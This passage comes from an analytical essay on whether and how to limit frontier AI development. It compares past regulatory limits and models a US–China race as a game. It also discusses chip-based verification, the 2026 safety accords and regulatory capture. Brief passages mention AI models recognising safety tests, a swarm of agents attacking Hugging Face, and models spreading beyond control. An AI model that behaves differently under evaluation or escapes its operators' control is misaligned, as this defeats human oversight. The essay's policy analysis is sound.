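In 1992, Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers, in return for target dates for its reviews. Typical approval times roughly halved by the end of the decade, although companies still had to prove that their drugs worked. Some of the earlier delay had therefore come from a shortage of staff.

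### Germany's nuclear phase-out

After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany decided to close all 17 of its nuclear reactors, and had closed ten by 2017. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020) trained a machine learning model on hourly electricity production data to predict how much each power plant would have produced with and without the closures. Coal plants, gas plants and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear power. Jarvis and colleagues estimated that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year, and put the total cost of the phase-out at $12 billion a year.

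The benefits were small by comparison. Jarvis and colleagues valued the reduction in nuclear waste and accident risk at $0.2 billion a year, or $2 billion on an extremely cautious assumption. They calculated that the phase-out would be worthwhile only if Germany had otherwise faced a one-in-three chance of a Fukushima-sized accident over 21 years. They cite an estimate that there is a 50% chance of such an accident somewhere in the world every 60 to 150 years. Germany had less than 4% of the world's reactors, which implies that its chance over the 21 years was about 1% at most.

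The number of deaths is uncertain because it is estimated from models. When Jarvis and colleagues used readings from pollution monitors instead of reported emissions, their estimate of the cost of the deaths fell from $8.7 billion to $4.3 billion a year. Their later journal version gave a lower range for the total cost, €3–8 billion a year. Estimates of all the deaths since the closures began vary even more. *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg* puts them at 5,800, while *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026), by the campaign group WePlanet, puts them at 24,000.

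Mark Delucchi, a researcher at Berkeley, told Grist that the study's question was too narrow, because everyone already knew that coal was probably worse for society than nuclear power. He thought the more important question was how much nuclear power the world should have in the long term. That is a fair criticism of the study as a guide to energy policy, but the study still shows that when a government limits a technology, it can remove one danger and increase another.

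The phase-out also remained popular, with 81% support in a 2015 survey. *Out of phase* (Deschenes, 2022) suggests that this is partly because people can easily picture a nuclear accident but can rarely attribute a death from air pollution to a particular power plant. Voters therefore may not push a government to correct a harmful limit.

### Data protection and new apps

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, restricts how companies use Europeans' personal data. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the law took effect, and the number of new apps per quarter fell by 47%.

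The apps that disappeared had only about 3.3% of total usage, so most people would hardly have missed them. The new apps that never appeared matter more, because developers can't easily tell in advance which apps will succeed. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%, almost as much as the total number of new apps. Janßen and colleagues estimate that consumers will eventually lose about a third of the benefit they get from apps, not counting any gain in privacy.

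Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) objected that the study had no control group and that Google was removing outdated and low-quality apps at the time. Apple's App Store lost only about a tenth of its apps after the law took effect, and had been losing them at a similar rate before. In the study's own data, apps by developers in the EU were about as likely to disappear as apps by developers in six other countries, including India and Japan. This could mean that the law affected developers everywhere, but we would also expect it if Google's removals were responsible.

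The Oxford criticism is convincing for the apps that disappeared but weaker for the drop in new apps, because the number of new apps also halved in Apple's store. The GDPR may not explain that whole drop, though, since Apple had tightened its rules against template-made apps in 2017. In a survey of 650 German developers by Janßen and colleagues, one in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch an app they had developed. So the GDPR probably reduced innovation, but by less than the headline numbers suggest.

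According to NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025), American investors' deals with EU start-ups fell from around 80 a month in 2014 to 50 after the EU's privacy law took effect, while their deals with American start-ups rose from 200 to about 350. Brookings, a Washington think tank, concludes that research broadly supports the view that the law hurt innovation.

### What AI rules have cost so far

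There is much less evidence about laws written specifically for AI. Semafor's *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds* describes a survey in which a third of developers at small European technology companies said they had removed or downgraded features to comply with requirements, while 60% had made no such changes. Many of the changes concerned data handling, so some of them resulted from the GDPR rather than the AI Act. Removing a feature can also benefit customers if the feature put them at risk.

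Investors treated the AI Act as better news for some companies than for others. *Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation* found that around April 2021, when the European Commission proposed the law, companies earned higher returns if they had a larger presence in the EU and were hiring AI staff faster. The study explains this by arguing that experience with European rules helps a company comply with new ones. If so, the law may favour established companies over newcomers. The result does not show that the law is good for the industry as a whole.

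Comparisons between Europe and other regions have given conflicting results about the effects of the EU's AI Act. The number of new AI companies in the EU fell relative to the United States after the Act was proposed in 2021, but approvals of AI medical devices did not change significantly. Most of these studies can measure only how companies prepared for the law, because many of its main duties have not started yet. The evidence does not yet show that the Act is either cheap or ruinous.

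### What made some limits cheaper

The six limits differ in ways that help to explain their costs.

| Limit | Scope | Review | Substitutes | Visibility of breaches | Commercial stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA pause | Two kinds of experiment | Meeting after seven months | Safer experiments | Fairly high | Small at first |
| Blinding lasers | One kind of weapon | Occasional conferences | Other weapons | High in use, low in storage | Small |
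| CFCs | Listed chemicals | Scientific review at least every four years | Available within years | High | Large, but producers could sell substitutes |
| Drug approval | All new drugs | No deadline until 1992 | Older drugs | High | Large |
| Nuclear phase-out | All reactors | No fixed review | Mostly coal, gas and imports | High | Large |
| GDPR | Almost all personal data | Official report every four years | Apps that use less data | Low | Large |

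Six cases are too few to separate these influences, and their costs are not all measured in the same way. Timing alone does not explain the pattern. Under Collingridge's dilemma, late limits should be expensive, as the nuclear phase-out was, but the limits on CFCs also came late and were not expensive.

The narrowest limits sacrificed the fewest benefits. A ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons resembles the ban on blinding lasers, because it forbids one act and leaves the rest of the technology alone. A low cap on training compute is more like Germany's nuclear phase-out, since it would also prevent useful work unrelated to the danger. When someone asked Aguirre whether red lines would stop innovation, he pointed to international cooperation on nuclear technology, according to Communications of the ACM's *AI Safety Connect Addresses a Key Concern at the U.N. General Assembly*. That comparison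 works for limits on the spread of nuclear weapons, but the German phase-out shows that a broader nuclear limit can do more harm than good. Frontier models are also harder to restrict narrowly than lasers, because a model needs largely the same skills to repair software as to attack it.

A review date keeps a mistaken limit from lasting indefinitely. The 1974 letter announced the Asilomar meeting, so scientists knew when they would reconsider the pause. The pause in the Sanders–Casar bill would instead last until a new department was ready. Congress could prolong it without a vote by underfunding the department, much as staff shortages delayed drug approvals. An adjustable pace limit with fixed review dates would avoid this.

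A review also needs new evidence. The NIH could relax its rules because scientists had tested the danger in mice. AI models, unlike bacteria, can increasingly recognise a safety test, so regulators might have to wait longer before they could safely relax a limit on AI.

The consequences also depend on what people use instead. If a government capped frontier models, a hospital could still use software that reads mammograms, and most offices could manage with last year's chatbot. Researchers who needed a better model to solve a problem would have no substitute. Strict rules for models on company servers could increase misuse if they drove customers to open-weight models without safeguards, which would be the equivalent of German coal. Rules covering both kinds of model would prevent this but would be harder to enforce.

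Limits are easier to enforce when outsiders can detect breaches. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after a government crackdown. A large training run also leaves traces outside the company, but a breach of Amodei's waiting period might not. Even in genetics, where researchers usually published their work, a team in San Francisco used bacterial DNA that the NIH had not yet approved, and the public found out only months later. The difficulty of detecting such breaches from outside strengthens the case for embedded evaluators.

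Commercial stakes are where AI compares least favorably with the technologies that were limited at low cost. In 1974, most scientists who worked with recombinant DNA were at universities and depended on public grants, which the NIH could withhold. AI companies answer to investors and hope to automate a large part of the world economy. DuPont's change of position on CFCs shows that large companies will accept a limit if they can still make money under it. AI companies might still make money under coordinated pacing, but a permanent ban on superintelligence would remove the product that many of their investors are paying for.

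### Disasters and inventions that never happened

All these comparisons suffer from selection bias, because nobody can observe the disasters or inventions that a limit prevented. With no victims to count, people may conclude that an averted danger was imaginary. Estimates of the harm avoided and the inventions lost have to come from models, whose results depend heavily on assumptions about what would have happened without the limit.

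The choice of cases can mislead too. People remember Asilomar partly because biotechnology flourished afterwards. If a pause had ended a small field in its first year, hardly anyone would remember it. In other cases, people paused and then chose not to set a limit. In 1925, the American manufacturer of the lead additive for petrol suspended sales after several workers who made it had died. An expert committee had seven months to investigate and found no good grounds for a ban, so sales resumed the next year. Leaded petrol then harmed children's brains for decades, and the last country to sell it for cars stopped only in 2021.

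The effects of an early limit are easiest to see when countries make different choices. Thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women took for morning sickness, caused severe deformities in more than 10,000 babies worldwide. The United States had only about 17 known cases, because the FDA had kept the drug off the market under the law in force before 1962. Differences between European and American rules could provide similar evidence about AI's effects on jobs, privacy or medical care. They would provide much less evidence about loss of control, because a system that escaped in one country could do damage in all of them.

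## Whether limits can hold among rivals, and who should set them

Rivals have a common reason to hold back, since none of them would be safe from another's accident. Each also has a reason to keep going, because a country that stops alone may lose its lead and still be harmed by a rival's accident.

### The race as a game

Game theorists describe such conflicts with a table of payoffs. In this example, countries A and B each choose either to restrain their AI development or to race. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. The numbers are illustrative.

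| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

The two countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Both would rather see mutual restraint than a race. But if B restrains itself, A gets 4 by racing and only 3 by restraining itself. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and nothing by restraining itself. A therefore races whatever it expects B to do. B reasons the same way, so each ends up with 2 when it could have had 3.

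Fear of accidents changes the payoffs. Suppose that each country that races reduces both countries' payoffs by 1.5 on average because of the danger it creates. Racing alone is then worth 4 − 1.5 = 2.5, so A no longer wants to race if it trusts B to restrain itself. A will still race if it expects B to, because racing together (−1) is slightly better than restraining alone (−1.5).

Inspection has a similar effect. Suppose inspectors have a 75% chance of catching a cheat early enough for the other country to start racing too. Cheating then yields 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 4 = 2.5 on average, and the country that kept its word gets 1.5 on average instead of 0.

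| A's payoff | Original game | With fear of accidents | With inspection | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Only A races | 4 | 2.5 | 2.5 | −0.1 |
| Only B races | 0 | −1.5 | 1.5 | −1.1 |
| Both race | 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| How likely B must be to restrain before A should | No likelihood is enough | 50% | 50% | 4% |

With both changes, A should restrain even if it thinks B will probably cheat. If B does cheat, A loses almost nothing by having restrained, while racing would give up the chance of a much better result. Even without any fear of accidents, inspectors only need to catch more than half of all cheats in time to make cheating a bad bet against a partner who restrains.

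But both rivals have to share the fear. If B thinks accidents are unlikely, it will race, and A, expecting this, will race too. Trump's remark that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" suggests that he thinks the original game's payoffs apply. Aguirre thinks a superintelligence would take power from whoever built it, so he sees racing as a mistake even if the rival races. In this example, that is true once the average loss from each racer exceeds 2.

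More rivals make restraint harder. If ten developers each have an independent 90% chance of keeping a promise, the chance that all ten keep it is only 35%. Some kinds of openness can also backfire. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models teams that can gain speed by sacrificing safety. In the model, disaster became more likely when the teams knew one another's capabilities, because a team that knew its lead was narrow would cut safety to keep it. Inspectors would therefore do better to report whether a rival is keeping the rules than how capable its best model is.

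### How close China is

The UN panel estimates that the United States has about five times as much computing power as China in the largest AI supercomputers. The gap between models is much smaller. Kapoor and Narayanan put open-weight models only months behind the best closed ones, and the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Amazon released Ergo, an American alternative, on 1 December. It passed 65% of the tasks in Amazon's own coding test, while Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85%, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). China's Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on two other coding tests.

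Amodei wants an extra year or two, but if democracies can slow down by no more than their lead, they would gain only a few months. Most of the extra time would have to come from an agreement with China or from measures that widen the lead.

One way to widen the lead would be to stop distillation, the training of a model on a stronger model's outputs. On 8 September, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict its use to build competing models. Chinese officials reportedly defended it in July as a standard technique. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026)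 quotes an unnamed American official who said the US government considered distillation the main reason for the narrowing gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

If the American official is right, slowing down is less risky than it looks. A company that depends on copying can't copy a model its rival hasn't released, so a delay at the frontier would slow the follower too. If the Chinese developers' own research matters more than copying, a delay would give away more of the lead.

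The other way is to restrict chips. American export controls limit sales of advanced chips to China, but the policy has been unsteady. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* describes an impasse over sales of Nvidia's H200 chip at the time of the two leaders' May summit. According to Fudan University, Secretary of State Marco Rubio acknowledged afterwards that Trump had announced China could buy certain chips. Meanwhile, a House committee advanced the MATCH Act, which would align American and allied controls on chipmaking equipment.

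Amodei wants to keep the export controls while seeking safety agreements with China. The controls could give American companies more time to be careful, but they also make an agreement harder to reach. Asia Times reported that before the September summit, Chinese commentators expected Washington to tighten its restrictions and thought it wanted talks because it feared losing the race. A government that sees safety talks as part of an effort to hold it back has little reason to trust them. Offering to relax some controls in return for inspections might help, but it would also give up part of America's lead.

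### The incident hotline

Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September produced a modest agreement between the US and China to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and hold a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American statement calling the technology "super intelligence" and the Chinese statement calling it AI. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that China's one-page account of the summit gave few details and that the two militaries also agreed to improve their crisis communications.

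The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, even though it does not limit what either country may build. If a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face broke into Chinese government servers, China might take it for an American attack. American officials could quickly call to explain what had happened and help stop the agents. The 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow did not limit any missiles either, and the first treaty to cap their long-range missiles came nine years later.

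Tsinghua University warns that strategic competition could overshadow the dialogue unless both governments match their policies to their stated aims. The best place to start may be a subject on which neither side gains by cheating. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in May that the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, according to Quartz (2026). Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reported that Amodei, at a UN Security Council meeting on 23 September, suggested narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. The prisoner's dilemma hardly applies there, because neither government wants terrorists to have a pandemic virus. Limits on the most capable models are much harder, because each country wants those models for itself.

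### What inspectors could check

A limit on very large training runs is the easiest to verify, because such runs need many chips and a lot of electricity. The table shows what a developer would need to reach three proposed thresholds in 100 days. The estimates are based on Nvidia H100 chips running at 40% of peak speed and drawing about 1.4 kilowatts each, including each chip's share of the power used by the rest of the server.

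| Threshold (operations) | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ (MIRI's draft treaty) | 290 | 0.4 megawatts |
| 10²⁵ (Sanders–Casar bill) | 2,900 | 4 megawatts |
| 10²⁷ (Aguirre's cap) | 290,000 | 400 megawatts |

A site that draws 400 megawatts is hard to hide from satellites because it needs large power lines and cooling equipment. Its power draw would be more than 40% of the 946 megawatts that Epoch AI estimates for the computing equipment at Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre operating in September. A cluster of 290 chips, however, could fit in an ordinary office building. The strictest cap is therefore the hardest to verify from outside, and MIRI's treaty would depend on knowing where almost every advanced chip is.

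Inspectors could start counting at the factory, because very few companies can make advanced chips. Each chip would go on a register with its owner and location. But the register would have to grow quickly. Epoch AI estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. At that rate, chips sold in a quarter three years from now would have 16 times as much computing power, and losing track of 1% of it would mean losing track of as much as 16% of what is sold in a quarter today. Chips sold before the register existed would also be hard to find.

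The next problem is finding out what registered chips are doing, since a data centre can answer customers' questions one week and train a forbidden model the next. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that each chip occasionally store a snapshot of the model it is working on, and that developers keep records of their training. Inspectors could then take a sample of chips and rerun parts of the training to check that the records matched the snapshots. If a forbidden run used 1% of the registered chips, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them 95% of the time. The method requires secure software on the chips, and it would not detect a run on unregistered ones.

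Counting chips also reveals little about improvements that need less compute, such as better post-training or new ways of organising agents. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in the year to mid-2026, and a treaty that covered only training would not limit that capacity. Amodei's waiting period is even harder to verify, because that requires someone inside the company.

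Embedded evaluators can do this within one country, but few governments would let a rival's inspectors read their leading company's code. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR, a friendly American nonprofit, found most informative, and a Chinese inspector would presumably see much less. As a compromise, each country could use its own evaluators inside companies and let foreign inspectors check only chips and data centres, but each government would then have to trust the other's evaluators.

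Steven Koonin, a physicist at the Hoover Institution, is pessimistic about enforcement. Koonin (2026) argues that rules on how people use AI within a country are broadly feasible, but that verifying limits on frontier development is fundamentally different from verifying earlier controls on technologies with both civilian and military uses. His argument is convincing for limits on research and for low compute caps, but less convincing for a high cap, which inspectors could probably enforce well enough to meet the more-than-half standard in the payoff example. However, a high cap would still allow the most dangerous models that can be built with compute below the cap.

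### What governments and companies promised in 2026

Governments and companies made several joint statements about frontier AI in the autumn of 2026. The table compares the three most prominent.

| | White House accord | Paris Call | UN call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 29 September | 9 November | 23 November |
| Signers | Trump and the leaders of six companies | Leaders of nine countries and nine companies | None; Guterres addressed all UN members |
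| Most specific content | Four layers of controls and audits | Developers must be able to shut down their models | A global framework for managing AI risks |
| Deadline | None | None | Within a year |
| Penalty for ignoring it | None | None | None |

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Each company should monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The accord creates no new legal duties, though it mentions that turning these measures into law may eventually make sense. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", according to *Trump's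 AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start".

Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the accord as asking companies to "partner with" an auditor, which apparently lets each company choose its own. The accord's four layers also concern only how a company supervises its models, so a company could comply fully and still improve them as fast as it liked.

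The Paris Call, published in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), goes further in places. It commits developers to install shutdown mechanisms that also work during training and internal use, which would have been relevant to OpenAI's agents because they had not reached any customer. The signers also agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format. Other passages are much weaker: developers will support outside testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and on incident reports, the signers see value in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

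The Dutch government's list of Paris Call signers includes France, Britain, Canada and Japan. The day after the meeting, Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies, which does not match the list. China, the United States, Google and Meta did not sign, although Bessent joined the discussion. OpenAI and Anthropic are the only companies that signed both the White House accord and the Paris Call. The declaration sets no common limits on risk, and the French Center for AI Safety, one of the groups behind the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, complained that it was too weak.

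At a summit in Barbados, Guterres asked governments to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight and more openness about serious incidents and near misses (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). They could start by agreeing on safety measures, testing and basic requirements for oversight (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because governments held the makers to account (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

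His call is the only one of the three with a deadline, but the deadline isn't binding, and his successor will have to pursue the call. It has some support. In September, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier models and a possible international oversight body, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

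None of these statements changes the incentive to race much, because signers face no inspections and no penalty for breaking their promises. The statements could still help prepare for an agreement that changes that incentive. Countries can't verify a limit on dangerous capabilities until they measure those capabilities in the same way, and the Paris Call at least commits its signers to work on shared measurements.

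### Whether leading companies want rules that protect them

An enforceable limit may still be bad if the companies it covers wrote it. Wei, Ezell and colleagues define regulatory capture in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* as industry co-opting regulation so that it puts private welfare ahead of public welfare.

Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics at George Washington University, makes this charge against Amodei's September essay. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei's fears are sincere but calls his plan "a series of proposals that all benefit Anthropic". The company was leading the race and preparing to sell shares, and the government would make its rivals adopt tests and audits that it already used. Karpf also rejects the comparison with bank supervisors, who have power because the law places them in banks. He thinks voluntary evaluators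 would be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's misleading accounts. He expects that an evaluator who earns a fifth as much as the Anthropic employees at the next desk will eventually apply for a job at the company.

Critics on the right make a similar complaint. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares safety rules for open models to a drug approval process that makers of expensive medicines designed to keep out cheap generics.

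The usual reply is that the proposals would bind the leading companies first. Amodei's November principles would spare small start-ups, and Anthropic's own waiting period is still much shorter than the one he wants in law. The principles also address part of Karpf's September criticism, because the testers would have legal powers.

That reply is good but incomplete. A company can accept a burden because it hurts rivals more, and mandatory safety tests might hurt developers of open-weight models in this way. But a rule that benefits Anthropic isn't regulatory capture for that reason alone, since it may benefit the public too, and the rule's details matter more than the company's motive. If companies choose and pay their own evaluators, Karpf's comparison with Enron's accountants is apt. A government could avoid this by assigning evaluators itself and paying them competitive salaries from a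 fee charged to developers. It could also make evaluators wait a few years before joining a company they had assessed.

### Whether governments can be trusted with the power

If governments make these decisions instead of companies, they can misuse that power. Bengio told the Security Council that the concentration of power is one of three major threats from AI, along with catastrophic misuse and loss of control. An agency that decides which models companies may train could favour the government's friends or demand changes unrelated to safety.

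Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, in which one court found unconstitutional retaliation, illustrates this fear. If the same government could block Anthropic's models, it might use that power to make the company drop its limits on mass surveillance. The danger is greater if the agency can act on secret evidence or vague standards.

Supporters of limits can reduce this risk by requiring the agency to publish its criteria and explain each refusal, and by letting companies appeal to a court. A law could also exclude the government's own contracts from the agency's decisions. These protections slow the agency down, which is a disadvantage if a model is already spreading through other people's computers. Emergency powers that expire after a few weeks unless a judge renews them would be a reasonable compromise.

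Leaving everything to the companies would not spread power either. A handful of executives already decide how quickly frontier models improve, and nobody outside their companies can vote them out. An agreement between the United States and China would likewise set rules for countries that had no part in it. At the Barbados summit, Prime Minister Mia Mottley said every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms.

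### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators depend on employees who will talk to them. On 9 October, OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside evaluator, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared OpenAI's statements about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

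Outsiders can't tell which account is right without knowing what information the researchers shared. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in protecting secrets, some of which would be dangerous in the wrong hands. But even if it followed its policies exactly, other employees may now hesitate to tell an evaluator something awkward. An evaluator who hears only what managers approve is much less useful.

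A month later, OpenAI signed the Paris Call, which says that companies' reporting lines should protect internal researchers and commits governments to provide confidential channels for whistleblowers. In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other outside assessors that give employees an approved way to talk to METR, at least within the agreed scope. A law could go further by protecting employees who give safety information to a licensed evaluator and by requiring a company that dismisses them to prove it had another reason.

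### What the public wants

Polls suggest that most Americans would accept a slower pace. AP-NORC, an American polling centre, titled its October 2026 results *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. People who hold this view may still disagree about which limits to set.

Survey questions that offer a trade-off are more useful. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of American adults said the government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if this meant developing AI more slowly. Only 9% wanted the government to develop AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules. In a 2025 Future of Life Institute survey, 64% of American adults said nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. The Gallup result is better evidence because the institute campaigns for such a ban and the phrase "proven safe" makes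 the cautious answer attractive.

Opinion on AI varies between countries. In 2025, Pew asked people in 25 countries whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Half of Americans were more concerned, compared with a median of 34% across all the countries. The question was about daily life, so the answers are weak evidence about support for a treaty on frontier models.

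Gallup and the Future of Life Institute also did not ask what people would want if China did not slow down, which is the hardest part of the choice. A better survey would let people choose whether the United States should slow down alone, slow down only if inspectors could confirm that China was doing the same, or not slow down at all. Many people who want more safety rules might still oppose a slowdown by the United States alone.
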